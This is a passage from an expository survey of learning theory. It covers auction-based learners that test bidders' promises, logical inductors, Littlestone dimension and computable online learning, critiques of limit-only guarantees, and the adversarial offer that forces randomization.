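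Another bidder always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the learner's choice of test rounds has nothing to do with the digits, each test adds 0.01 to this bidder's record on average. The record goes to infinity, so again the learner can reject the bidder only finitely many times. Its estimates must eventually be at least 0.49 when the sure amount is 0.3 and at least 0.6 when it is 0.6, so it has to earn at least 0.545 on average. Further bidders that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on for the digit raise this to 0.55. A learner that can't predict the digits can earn that much only by following the sensible policy in all but a share of rounds that shrinks to zero. In general, if the sure amounts are xₜ, the learner's average reward must be at least the average of max(½, xₜ).

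The bidders promise slightly less than 0.5 because a promise of exactly 0.5 would let the learner cover a bidder while rejecting it infinitely often. The bidder's record would wander up and down like the winnings of someone betting on a fair coin, with lows that go to minus infinity. The learner could then cover the bidder by rejecting it only in rounds when the record had just reached a new low.

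If a learner's class contains only the experts "always take the digit", which averages 0.5, and "always take the sure amount", which averages 0.45, the learner can be Hannan consistent while earning 0.5. To require 0.55, we would have to add a third expert that switches between them. With bidders, we don't need this addition, because the promises already show which recommendation is better in each round.

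### An auction among the bidders

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a learner can meet both conditions by giving each bidder an account in a virtual currency, which starts at zero, and holding an auction in every round:

1. Each bidder recommends an option and promises a reward. Its bid equals its promise, or its entire wealth if that is less.
2. The highest bid wins, with ties broken in any way. The learner takes the winner's recommended option and announces the winning bid as its own estimate.
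3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every bidder, winner or not, receives an allowance.

Each bidder's total allowance must grow without limit, but the average amount that all the bidders together receive per round must go to zero. One schedule that works gives bidder i an allowance of 1/(n·i²) in round n. The first bidder then gets 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, and the second gets a quarter as much each round. Even if the list of bidders is infinite, their allowances in round n add up to only about 1.64/n.

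For example, suppose the first of two options always gives a reward of 0 and the second always gives ½. Bidder 1 recommends the first option and promises 1. Bidder 2 recommends the second option and promises ½. Bidder 1 wins ties.

| Round | Wealth of 1 and 2 | Bids of 1 and 2 | Winner | Learner's estimate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0.25 | 1, 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
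| 3 | 0.50, 0.38 | 0.50, 0.38 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.33, 0.46 | 0.33, 0.46 | 2 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.58, 0.56 | 0.58, 0.50 | 1 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.20, 0.61 | 0.20, 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.37, 0.65 | 0.37, 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.51, 0.69 | 0.51, 0.50 | 1 | 0.51 | 0 |

Bidder 1 loses all its wealth every time it wins. It must then save up its allowance until it can outbid ½ again, which takes longer each time because the allowance keeps shrinking. Its next wins come in rounds 13, 22 and 36, and it wins fewer than 30 times in the first million rounds. Bidder 2 gets back what it pays, so its wealth grows by its allowance, and the learner never rejects it again after round 4.

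A bidder can profit by promising a little less than it delivers, but only while it has no close competitors. If the better option always gave a reward of 0.8, a rich class would include a bidder that promised exactly 0.8. That bidder would outbid those that promised less and would break even, as firms do in a competitive market.

### Why the auction meets both conditions

The proof consists of keeping track of the money. After T rounds, the bidders' total wealth equals all the allowances so far, plus all the rewards, minus all the winning bids. Each winning bid is also the learner's estimate for that round, so

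total overestimation = total allowance − total wealth.

No bidder can bid more than it has, so no bidder's wealth is ever negative, and the total overestimation is at most the total allowance. In the first eight rounds of the example, the two bidders receive 3.40 points of allowance and have 0.85 left, so the learner has overestimated by 2.55 points. Even if there are infinitely many bidders, they receive only about 24 points in total over a million rounds under the schedule above, so the learner overestimates by at most about 0.000024 per round on average. In general, the average overestimation goes to zero because the average allowance does.

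For coverage, let a bidder's test set be the rounds it has won. If the learner rejects the bidder in some round, the bidder's promise was higher than the winning bid. The bidder must have been too poor to bid its full promise, so its wealth was below 1. That wealth consists of its allowances plus, for each earlier win, the reward minus the bid it paid. Since it never paid more than it promised, its wealth is at least its total allowance plus its record. Therefore

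record < 1 − total allowance.

The bidder's total allowance grows without limit, so if the learner keeps rejecting the bidder, the bidder's record in those rounds must go to minus infinity, as coverage requires.

The argument makes no assumption about how the rewards arise, so they can even come from an opponent who knows the learner's program. It also doesn't depend much on the type of auction. Oesterheld and colleagues say that an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid would work just as well. The learner needs slightly more computing time than its bidders, as the next section explains.

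### What testing costs

In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld explains why the learner should keep giving money even to a bidder that has failed every test: a bidder with an excellent method might do badly in its first hundred rounds through bad luck. A learner that cut this bidder off for good would never find out that its method was excellent. By contrast, an algorithm in *infra bayesian haggling* follows the hypothesis that promises the most until experience falsifies it, and then drops it. That works for hypotheses that experience can definitively refute. But if a bidder promises that a random reward will average 0.6, no finite run of failures can prove it wrong.

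If the allowances didn't shrink, bidders with absurd promises would control a fixed share of the rounds forever. Shrinking the allowances more slowly gives a good bidder its first chance sooner, but it does the same for all the bad bidders, and the learner spends more rounds on them even after it has found the good one.

Logical inductors avoid most of this loss. They can give an unproven trader a budget so small that its orders hardly move the prices, and if it trades well, its profits will make it rich. The learner can't take an action to a small degree, so to test a bidder that gives disastrous advice, it has to follow the advice and suffer the consequences. It will do so infinitely often, though ever more rarely.

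As a result, the learner's choices converge only in frequency. Suppose it must repeatedly say how much it would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads. A logical inductor's price for an unpredictable claim like this converges to 50 cents. Oesterheld says that a boundedly rational inductive agent will give every possible answer infinitely often, including $1, although the share of rounds it answers correctly approaches 100%. So treating the choice of a probability as a decision and running the auction on it isn't enough to get the strong guarantees of logical induction.

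### What the learner is guaranteed to earn

The results for the pi example hold much more generally. In all of them, the learner covers every efficiently computable bidder.

Suppose that in each round t the learner can easily identify an option that is sure to give a reward of at least Lₜ, and that an efficient program can compute Lₜ. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, in the limit, the learner's average reward is then at least the average of the Lₜ. The proof uses a bidder that recommends this option and promises Lₜ. The bidder's record can never fall below zero, so the learner eventually stops rejecting it, and from then on the learner's estimates are at least Lₜ. Because the learner doesn't overestimate, its rewards must be at least that high on average.

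As a consequence, the learner is protected against Dutch books in the long run. If it can always decline a bookie's bets and get a reward of 0.5, it can't go on averaging less than 0.5. The result also applies to problems that are too hard to solve exactly. Suppose a delivery company can't find the shortest route each morning, but a fast program can always find a route that is provably worth at least 0.7. The learner must then average at least 0.7, by using that program or something better.

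Suppose an option's payoffs are independent random draws, and an efficient program can compute their means μₜ. Then the learner's average reward is almost surely at least the average of the μₜ. The proof uses bidders that promise μₜ − ε. By the law of large numbers, such a bidder gains about ε per test in the long run, so its record can't go to minus infinity. For example, a learner that repeatedly chooses between a sure 0.6 and a lottery ticket with a 70% chance of paying 1 must average at least 0.7. The two conditions thus imply that a lottery is worth its expected reward, which Bayesian decision theory assumes from the start.

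For payoffs that only look random, such as digits of pi, the theorem defines pseudorandomness with selection rules, much as logical induction does. The average difference between the payoff and μₜ must go to zero over any infinite set of rounds that a program can pick out in advance within a certain time limit. The proof is the same as for random payoffs, except that the learner's decisions about when to test the bidder serve as the selection rule, so the time limit must be long enough for the learner's calculations. If the digits were unpredictable only to the bidders, a learner that could predict them might test the bidder only on zeros.

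Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a version about gamblers, for options that pay 0 or 1. Suppose no gambler that can run within the time limit can get unboundedly rich by betting at even odds on the option's payoffs. Then the learner averages at least ½. If it kept earning less, it would have to keep rejecting a bidder that promised slightly less than ½, and that bidder's tests would yield more zeros than ones. A gambler could then get unboundedly rich by betting a small fraction of their capital on zero in each test round.

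The learner doesn't have to test bidders fairly. Suppose an option gives a reward of 1 in even rounds and 0 in odd rounds, and a bidder recommends it every time with a promise of 0.45. The learner can test this bidder only in odd rounds and then reject it forever, although the option's average reward is 0.5. This does no harm if the class also includes a bidder that promises 1 in even rounds and nothing in odd ones. That bidder keeps its promises whenever the learner tests it, so the learner must expect a reward of 1 in even rounds and receive it on average. Unfair testing is a problem only when the learner can see a pattern that no bidder in the class can use.

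### Why rewards alone are not enough

A simpler theory would drop the promises and have the learner follow whichever policies earned the most when it tried them. This extends what psychologists call the *law of effect*, the tendency of animals to repeat responses that brought them satisfaction. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that the simpler theory fails because the learner may try different policies on different problems.

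In their example, the learner picks one of several numbers between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its reward. Suppose odd rounds offer 0.2 and 0.4, and even rounds offer 0.6 and 0.9. One policy always picks the largest number and averages 0.65. Another picks the smallest number above ½ if there is one, and otherwise the largest, and averages 0.5. If the learner tries the better policy only in odd rounds and the worse one only in even rounds, their observed averages are 0.4 and 0.6, so the learner prefers the worse policy.

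This can't last when bidders make promises. A bidder that recommends the largest number can promise 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.9 in even ones. Its record is then zero whichever rounds the learner tests it in, so the learner has to stop rejecting it and earn 0.65 on average. A promise effectively adjusts the score for how good the options are in that round.

Testing all policies on similar problems instead would require knowing in advance which similarities matter. Testing one policy in even rounds and the other in odd rounds would be fair if the rewards didn't depend on the round number, but in the example they do. For any fixed rule for when to test each policy, some series of problems makes the comparison unfair.

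Random testing would solve this problem, as it does in medical trials, so the argument shows that promises are necessary only for a learner that doesn't randomize. Exp4 scores its experts by reward alone, and its guarantee holds because it chooses at random. Whether the bidder criterion improves on Exp4 depends largely on whether rationality should require access to random numbers that the environment can't predict, a question discussed in the section on untaken actions.

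Promises also have a drawback, which is that the learner only has to match what reliable bidders promise, even if their advice is worth more. If a chess adviser always recommends the best move but never promises more than a 10% chance of winning, the learner can ignore the adviser once it estimates its own chance of winning at 10%. Usually the class contains another bidder that recommends the same moves and promises more. But if no bidder in the class can predict how well the advice will turn out, the criterion may give the learner no reason to follow it.

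### Other learners built on auctions

The idea of letting an auction decide who acts is much older than this criterion. Holland (1985) described a "bucket brigade" of simple rules, each of which bids to act when its condition applies. A winning rule pays its bid to the rules that set up the situation and collects a share of the bids of the rules that follow it. It survives only if it earns more than it pays. Payments travel backward along a successful chain, so a rule can earn money from a reward that arrives several steps later. The bidders described above get only the reward of the round they won, which is one reason long plans need separate treatment.

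In the 1990s, Eric Baum developed this into the Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek. It has stricter property rights, under which one agent at a time owns the right to act and sells it to the highest bidder. *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* explains that the market price comes to approximate the future reward from using a given agent. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) reported that the machine solved harder block-stacking puzzles than any earlier learning program.

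Others had trouble repeating this success. In *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber rebuilt a later version and wrote that making it stable "still seems to remain an art". When they supplied five good rules by hand, the system reached stacks of 20 blocks within 800 puzzles. When it had to discover the rules itself, it typically got stuck at five blocks. Adding new agents alongside the five good rules also slowed it down a lot, probably because a newcomer always won its auctions. Oesterheld and colleagues' shrinking allowance limits this kind of disruption, but only in the long run.

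Later work has tried to give these systems a firmer theoretical basis. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits Baum with observing that an agent should bid the total reward expected from letting it act. According to *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), Chang and colleagues proved in 2020 that this works if the winner pays the second-highest bid. The best overall policy is then an equilibrium, in which no agent can increase its immediate profit by bidding differently. This result leaves open whether agents who start out bidding badly will reach the equilibrium, which is the kind of question coverage addresses. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, place the boundedly rational inductive agent in this tradition. They call precise theoretical results the most pressing need, and particularly want to extend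 that agent's coverage guarantee to markets that handle decisions with many steps.

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) runs a Baum-style auction among agents that are each a language model with different instructions. The first time a new agent is eligible to act, the system sets its bid just above the highest competing bid, so every newcomer is tested at least once. The bid then stays fixed, and agents that run out of money are removed. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a population of agents restricted to short outputs improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run, but the average over runs was 43.9%. The same model without the restrictions scored 51.9%.

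They also prove that if a situation keeps recurring with fixed payoffs, and there is always some chance that a nearly optimal agent will join, the highest surviving bid in that situation ends up within a small margin of what the best possible agent would earn. Unlike coverage, this theorem doesn't protect any particular agent, so a good agent can go bankrupt through bad luck, and the system then depends on another good one arriving. Oesterheld and colleagues' learner keeps funding the same bidder until its luck evens out, and its guarantee also holds when situations never repeat and payoffs change.

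## Choosing the class: computation, size and speed of learning

If the hypothesis class is too small, even a foolish learner can meet the no-outperformance condition, and if it is too large, no learner that runs on a computer can. The theories of traders and bidders limit the class to hypotheses that run within a given time.

### What a time limit asks of the learner

In the repeated bet on digits of pi, a learner that always takes the sure 0.6 passes as long as no rival can predict the digits in time. Round t uses the 2^t-th digit, and known methods for computing it take at least about 2^t steps. If no shortcut exists, that is too slow for any program whose running time is polynomial in t. If the limit is raised to 4^t steps, a program can compute every digit and average 0.8, so the same learner fails. In general, the learner has to exploit every pattern that a rival could find within the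 limit, but no others.

Oesterheld and colleagues usually admit all hypotheses computable in O(g(t)) time, for some chosen function g. The program that computes a hypothesis can take at most C × g(t) steps in round t, where the constant C can differ between programs. Garrabrant and colleagues limit traders to polynomial time, but say their construction would also work with a linear-time limit, although the prices would then lack some of the properties they prove.

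A time limit is a crude substitute for the "cost of thinking" that Savage wanted to include. It caps effort but doesn't lower a program's score for effort below the cap, so a program that uses all its time to average 0.601 ranks above one that averages 0.6 almost instantly. Because C can be as large as we like, the limit also doesn't rule out any behavior over finitely many rounds. For example, the class includes a program that stores the first billion answers in a table and guesses after that.

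### Why the learner needs more time than its rivals

The learner usually can't belong to the class. A bidder could run the learner's program in every round. Whenever there are at least two options and the learner's estimate is below 1, this bidder recommends an option the learner won't choose and promises a reward of 1. Otherwise it promises 0. The learner keeps rejecting the bidder but never tests it, because a test requires taking the recommended option. The bidder's record therefore stays at 0, and the learner fails to cover it.

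The bidder takes hardly more time than the learner, so if the learner ran in O(g(t)) time, the bidder would too and would be in the class. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that no O(g(t)) learner can cover all O(g(t)) bidders. The only exception is a learner whose estimate is below 1 in only finitely many of the rounds that offer a choice. If every round offers a choice, such a learner avoids overestimating only if its rewards average 1.

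Hilary Putnam used an argument of this type in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, who was looking for a formal rule for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Putnam showed that any computable rule of this sort misses some computable pattern. He chose each observation to go against the rule's forecast, and the same construction rules out a computable version of Solomonoff's predictor.

The argument is less restrictive for a time-limited class. The learner has to be outside the class, but it can still be a program that runs slightly slower than the time limit allows. If the class contains every computable hypothesis, no computer can run a learner outside it.

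The auction learner needs very little more time than its bidders. If they run in O(g(t)) time, it can run in O(g(t)q(t)) time, where q is any easily computed function that goes to infinity, however slowly. It does this by admitting bidders gradually. A bidder can't win an auction before it receives its first allowance, so the learner doesn't have to run it until then. For example, suppose bidder i joins in round 10^i and needs at most i × g(t) steps. After a billion rounds, the learner is running nine bidders, which take at most 45 × g(t) steps in total. To choose the winner, it only has to find the largest of nine numbers. The drawback is that the twentieth bidder can't join until round 10^20.

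The learner must also be able to list its bidders. If the class has a time limit, the learner can time each program and ignore any that exceeds the limit. But no program can list exactly the programs that produce an answer in every round, which is another way to see why the result doesn't extend to the class of all computable bidders.

The logical induction algorithm needs far more computation. For each list of prices its market maker tries, the algorithm has to check how much the trading firm could gain under every combination of truth values for the sentences the firm trades. Fifty sentences have about 10^15 combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" but don't state it, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions.

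Part of this extra work is needed because the market's prices for logically connected claims have to fit together, while the auction only has to pick one bid. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether strengthening the bidder criterion could yield similar coherence.

### The best program within the limit

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a different standard in the 1990s, called *bounded optimality*. Roughly, an agent program is boundedly optimal if it is the best in some set of programs with limited resources, such as those that can run on a given machine. This program belongs to the set, so diagonalization is no obstacle. If the set is finite, a best program always exists.

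The best program can be hard to find. In the first 1,000 rounds of the bet on digits of pi, the best small program may well be one that stores the right 1,000 answers in a table, and a designer who can't compute the digits can't identify it. The designer could instead look for a program that does best on average over many possible problems, but would then have to assign probabilities to those problems, including probabilities for digits of pi. Oesterheld and colleagues describe bounded optimality as moving the decision problem up a level, from the agent to the design of the agent, and add that the designer may then face the same paradoxes of self-reference as the agent.

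A boundedly optimal program behaves as well as possible from the first round, but is generally hard to design. The auction learner is easy to write down for any class that a program can list, but it is guaranteed to behave sensibly only in the long run.

### Infinite classes with a single bound

The regret bounds in the section on experts depended on the number of experts or their starting weights. Neither measure works for an uncountable class, whose members can't all appear on one list. A third measure of size, the *Littlestone dimension*, works for some of these classes.

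In each round, an opponent names a point, the learner predicts its label, 0 or 1, and the opponent reveals the correct label. A hypothesis is a function that assigns a label to every point. Suppose for now that at least one hypothesis in the class agrees with every label the opponent reveals.

For example, the points might be the numbers 1 to 7, with eight hypotheses, one for each threshold from 1 to 8. Each hypothesis labels a point 1 if it is at or above the threshold and 0 if it is below, so the hypothesis with threshold 8 labels all seven points 0. The opponent first asks about 4 and declares the learner's answer wrong, which leaves four possible thresholds. If they are 1 to 4, the opponent asks about 2 next, and if they are 5 to 8, it asks about 6. It declares that answer wrong too, which leaves two thresholds. One more question separates them, so the opponent can force a third mistake.

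Its plan is a tree of questions, with one branch from each question for each of the two labels. The class *shatters* the tree if, for every path from top to bottom, some hypothesis gives exactly the labels along that path. The Littlestone dimension, which is 3 here, is the depth of the deepest tree that the class shatters, counting only trees whose paths are all the same length.

An opponent can always force as many mistakes as the dimension, and Nick Littlestone proved in 1988 that it can force no more. *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) describes his method, the Standard Optimal Algorithm, as achieving exactly this number. The learner keeps track of the hypotheses that fit all the labels so far. When a new point arrives, it splits them by the label they give it, 0 or 1, and predicts the label of the group with the larger dimension. The two groups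 can't both have the dimension of the whole, because we could then join their deepest trees under the new point and get a deeper tree than the dimension allows. So each mistake leaves the learner with a group of lower dimension. If the dimension starts at d, then after d mistakes the remaining hypotheses agree on every point, and the learner makes no more mistakes.

An uncountable class can have a small dimension. Suppose the class has one hypothesis for each real number, which labels that number 1 and every other number 0. A learner that predicts 0 until it sees a 1 makes at most one mistake, so the dimension is 1.

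If no hypothesis fits all the labels, the learner can still aim for low regret. With this class and 1,000 rounds, 1,001 experts are enough. One always predicts 0. Each of the others has its own round, and predicts 1 in that round and whenever the number from that round comes up again, and 0 otherwise. One of these experts always makes the same predictions as the best hypothesis: the first expert if the hypothesis's number never comes up, and otherwise the expert whose round is the one where it first appears. Exponential weights over these experts keeps the expected regret below about 59 points, although the class is uncountable.

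Shai Ben-David, Dávid Pál and Shai Shalev-Shwartz introduced this method in 2009 for every class of finite dimension d, and apparently also gave the dimension its name. The method uses one expert for each way of choosing at most d of the T rounds. Each expert runs Littlestone's algorithm and reverses the algorithm's prediction in the chosen rounds. The regret bound grows like √(dT ln T), and the three also showed that no learner can do better than √(dT), up to a constant factor. Noga Alon, Omri Ben-Eliezer and colleagues removed the logarithmic factor in 2021, so √(dT) is the correct rate. *Littlestone Dimension and Its Dual* (2026) notes that the classes of finite dimension are exactly those for which this kind of learning is possible. These classes also correspond to stable formulas, a notion that arose independently in model theory.

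Thresholds on the whole interval from 0 to 1 have infinite dimension, because the opponent can ask about ½, then ¼ or ¾, and so on forever. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) gives the general result. If the dimension is infinite, an opponent that follows a random path down a shattered tree of depth T makes any learner's regret average T/2, even though some hypothesis in the class makes no mistakes. Randomizing doesn't help the learner, because each label is a fair coin toss.

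This example also shows that a guarantee based on starting weights can mean little. The thresholds at fractions can be listed, so exponential weights can drive regret per round to zero against each of them. Suppose the opponent keeps halving the interval and picks each label with a coin toss. Any given threshold will almost certainly soon fall outside the remaining interval. From then on it gives the same label every time and is wrong about half the time, as the learner is, so its lead over the learner stops growing. Yet after any number of rounds T, the threshold at some fraction with a large denominator has been right every time, while the learner has made about T/2 mistakes.

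Like the class of thresholds at fractions, time-limited classes have infinite Littlestone dimension, because for any finite series of questions and any labels, some program in the class stores those labels in a table. Against such a class, a learner can have a bound that depends on the rival, but no useful bound that covers all rivals by the same date.

### Can a program do the learning?

Littlestone's algorithm requires the learner to compute the dimensions of possibly infinite sets of hypotheses, which may be impossible for any program. In *On Computable Online Learning*, Hasrati and Ben-David (2023) constructed a class with finite Littlestone dimension for which no program achieves the optimal number of mistakes. For another class, described in a less computable way, no program achieves any finite bound on mistakes.

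Hasrati and Ben-David also point out that a learner can meet the optimal bound and still make needless mistakes. Take the thresholds on the numbers 1 to 1,024, with the labels the other way round (1 up to some number and 0 after it), and add one hypothesis that labels only the nine numbers from 1,025 to 1,033 with a 1. The dimension is 10. If the opponent first asks about 1,025 and the label is 1, only the added hypothesis fits, so a sensible learner makes no more mistakes. But a learner that then gets each of the other eight numbers wrong once still counts as optimal, because its nine mistakes are within the bound of 10. They therefore define a stricter standard, under which the learner must make the fewest possible mistakes from any point onward. They show that sometimes a program can achieve the ordinary optimum but no program can meet the stricter standard.

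One way to try to fix the problem is to build computability into the dimension. *Effective Littlestone Dimension* (Delle Rose, Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2024) defines the effective dimension as the smallest d for which some program can take any tree of depth d + 1 and find a path that no hypothesis follows. If a program that always gives an answer can learn a class with at most d mistakes, the effective dimension is at most d. To find the path, we run the learner down the tree and take the branch it didn't predict at each step. It makes d + 1 mistakes along this path, which can't happen if a hypothesis in the class follows it.

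The converse fails, by a proof similar to Putnam's. To build a class on which a given program fails, we ask the program for the label of 1 and, while it runs, keep requiring that 2, 3, 4 and so on have the same label as 1. If it never answers, the class contains two hypotheses, all 0s and all 1s, and the program has failed to make a prediction. If it answers once we have reached 500, we give the numbers from 1 to 500 the label opposite to its answer and ask about 501 in the same way. Either the program eventually fails to answer, or it is wrong every time, and the class has at most two members. Delle Rose and colleagues combine such classes for all programs into a single class of effective dimension 2 that no program can learn with a bounded number of mistakes. If the learner knows in advance how large the numbers in the questions can get, the effective dimension does give the best bound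 that a program can achieve.

The situation is better if a program can list the hypotheses. Kalociński and Steifer (2025), in *Computable universal online learning*, cite recent proofs that every such class with finite Littlestone dimension has a computable learner with a fixed limit on its mistakes. They then ask what happens if the number of mistakes must be finite on every sequence but needn't have a common limit. Thresholds on the whole numbers can be learned in this way. A learner can predict 0 until it sees a 1, at some number n, and then make at most about log₂ n more mistakes while finding the threshold. The opponent can make n as large as it likes, so these mistakes have no common limit.

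Being able to list the hypotheses isn't enough for this weaker goal. The opponent's labels must agree with some hypothesis at every stage, but that hypothesis can change from one stage to the next. If each hypothesis assigns 1 to one whole number and 0 to all the others, the opponent can answer 0 forever, although no hypothesis is 0 everywhere. An opponent can use this freedom to follow a sequence that no program can compute, even if every hypothesis in the class is computable. Kalociński and Steifer prove that a program can achieve regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds exactly when some program can list a set of computable functions that includes everything the opponent could follow in this way. A learner that only has to handle labels consistent with the class may loop forever on any others, whereas a learner with low regret has to answer whatever labels it sees. Because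 of this difference, some classes that no program can list are learnable in the first setting but not in the second.

These results show what programs can do with no limit on time. Another line of work gives the learner only a *consistency oracle*, a subroutine that checks whether any hypothesis in the class fits a given set of labels. According to *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026), Kozachinskiy and Steifer found such a learner that makes at most on the order of 256^d mistakes, and proved a lower bound of 3^d. For d = 3, the lower bound is 27 mistakes, compared with 3 for Littlestone's algorithm. *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (2026) extends the approach to labels that no hypothesis fits. Its learners' regret per round also goes to zero, and the number of oracle calls they make depends on measures of the class's size.

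### Does the order of the list do the real work?

Most of the guarantees for traders and bidders hold only in the limit, which critics of logical induction consider a serious defect. The criterion rules out unlimited gains for a trader but doesn't limit how long the learner can take to stop those gains. A logical inductor could price every sentence at zero for the first 10^100 days and still satisfy the criterion.

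The critics' second example works in the other direction. Suppose the trading firm stops adding traders after the first 10^100. Since one trader joins each day, nobody would ever see a difference in the prices. But the altered algorithm no longer has a guarantee against the remaining traders, so the proofs of nearly all the theorems about logical inductors no longer apply to it. The critics argue that if the early prices are good, the criterion can't be the reason.

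In their view, the order of the traders matters much more. A comparison with finding the square root of 2 shows why. One method tries all fractions in an arbitrary order and keeps the best so far. Newton's method, starting from 1, gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.414216. Both methods converge, so a proof of convergence is no reason to prefer one to the other. Similarly, the proof that the logical induction algorithm works holds for any order of traders, even one that puts 10^100 useless traders first.

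Kosoy, whose theory of incomplete models has the same kind of guarantee, replies that learners unavoidably converge faster for some hypotheses than for others. If two hypotheses agree on the first million observations, no learner can distinguish them before then. The speed of Bayesian learning also varies, depending on the initial probability of the correct hypothesis. People likewise take longer to notice complicated patterns than simple ones.

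One can prove that no learner can ensure that, after some date, every trader in the class multiplies its money by at most a fixed factor. Suppose the learner can't predict a block of three digits far out in pi, and so prices each of the 1,000 possibilities at about 0.1 cents. Some trader in the class has the right block stored in its program and can turn $1 into $1,000. With longer blocks, other traders can multiply their money by even more.

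Kosoy's other reply is that the constructions do provide bounds, which depend on the trader's weight. For example, a copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars can gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars from the logical induction algorithm. This also limits the learner's mistakes. Suppose the earlier trader, which buys future theorems priced below 95 cents, one share at a time, is tenth on the list with a budget of $1. It gains at least 5 cents per purchase, so it can make at most about 123,000 purchases. If the trader in tenth place instead reinvests everything it earns, its money grows by at least 5% each time, and the limit falls to about 170. Like the ln(1/w) bound for a Bayesian mixture, this limit grows with the logarithm of 1 over the trader's weight.

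This calculation also supports the critics' view that the order matters. There are about 10^30 programs up to 100 bits long, so a trader with a 100-bit program could be roughly 10^30th on the list. Even if it reinvests, it could then make up to on the order of 10^31 purchases. Kosoy suggests weighting traders by program length, as Solomonoff did for predictors, on the grounds that simpler patterns are more likely to be important. With a weight of 2^(−100), the same trader could make only about 1,400 purchases. The two versions differ only in their weights, and both satisfy the criterion.

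Kosoy acknowledges that nobody has worked out what good properties this choice would have. Changing the programming language alters Solomonoff's weights by at most a constant factor, but Kosoy doesn't know whether logical inductors built from different languages would be similar. Some of the theorems can still hold if the list of traders is shortened. The theorem about learning patterns of provable sentences needs only one trader for each pattern and margin of error, so it still holds for every pattern whose traders are on the shortened list.

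The order matters for bidders too. Under the schedule in the previous section, bidder i receives an allowance of 1/(n·i²) in round n. If they have won no auctions, the third bidder can first afford to bid 0.5 after about 50 rounds, the fifth after about 150,000, and the tenth after about 3 × 10^21. With an allowance of 1/(√n·i²), which the bidder criterion also permits, the tenth bidder needs only about 660 rounds, but the limit on total overestimation over a million rounds rises from about 24 points to about 3,300, or 0.0033 per round.

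### Why nobody can compute the waiting time

Even when the number of mistakes is limited, the time they take may not be. The trader that reinvests can make only about 170 purchases, but it must wait for a proof after each one, and the waits can grow enormously. Meanwhile, the learner can keep underpricing other theorems.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this problem has no general solution. Suppose a computable function f could tell us, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the learner's price is sure to stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. We could then find out whether any given sentence is a theorem by running two searches in parallel:

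1. Look for a proof of the sentence. If one turns up, the answer is yes.
2. Look for a margin and a day later than the one f gives for that margin, on which the price is further than the margin from $1. If one turns up, the answer is no.

If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds, and by the definition of f the second never does. If it isn't a theorem, its price converges to a limit below $1. For a small enough margin, the price then stays too low from some day onward, and the second search succeeds. So one of the two searches always ends, and it gives the right answer. But no program can decide for every sentence whether it follows from axioms as strong as those of Peano arithmetic, so f can't be computable.

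The argument applies to every logical inductor, so neither a faster algorithm nor a better order of traders can avoid it. The critics therefore find the comparison with other asymptotic results misleading, because a proof that an algorithm eventually works is encouraging when there is hope of later showing that it works soon, and here that hope is ruled out for theorems in general. Kosoy is interested in forecasting, not formal logic, and expects that in forecasting the total error has a bound that depends on a hypothesis's initial weight, like standard regret bounds.

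The result also doesn't rule out bounds on narrower families of sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest studying the tradeoff between a logical inductor's running time and its speed of convergence. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, want a theory that predicts which decisions are too hard for a person or machine with given computing resources. They note that logical induction, which Critch co-invented, gives no upper bounds on what a limited reasoner can do and no usable estimates of how much computation a particular task needs.

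## Untaken actions and the need to randomize

Regret compares the learner's rewards with those that other actions would have earned. If the learner can't see those rewards, it can estimate them by choosing at random, as Exp4 does. The problem is deeper when the rewards depend on what the learner was going to choose. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is tested by having it drive carefully on some days, picked at random, and more aggressively on others. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same on both, and careful driving may well get better results. But once cars that always drive carefully are common and everyone knows they never take risks, other drivers cut them off, and trips take much longer than they did in the test.

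### The adversarial offer

Oesterheld and colleagues reduce the problem to a choice between two options, which they call the Simplified Adversarial Offer. Option a₀ always pays ½. Option a₁ pays 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀ on this problem and 0 otherwise, so a deterministic agent that chooses a₁ always gets 0.

Suppose a logically omniscient agent always takes the better option and doesn't randomize. It knows what its own program will do. If the program takes a₀, then a₁ is worth 1, so the agent should take a₁. If the program takes a₁, then a₁ is worth 0, so the agent should take a₀. Both cases are contradictory, so no such agent can exist.

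A deterministic learner that faces the offer repeatedly always has high regret. Suppose it takes a₀ in k of T rounds, which earns k/2. A rival that always took a₀ would get T/2. By the usual accounting, a rival that always took a₁ would get k, because a₁ was worth 1 in exactly the k rounds in which the learner turned it down. The learner's regret is therefore

max(k, T − k)/2,

which is at least T/4. Over 1,000 rounds, a learner that always takes a₀ earns 500 points and has a regret of 500. One that alternates between the options earns only 250 and has a regret of 250. So the learner that earns half as much has half the regret, and neither is Hannan consistent. The 1,000 points credited to "always take a₁" are also fictitious, since a learner that really did always take a₁ would earn nothing.

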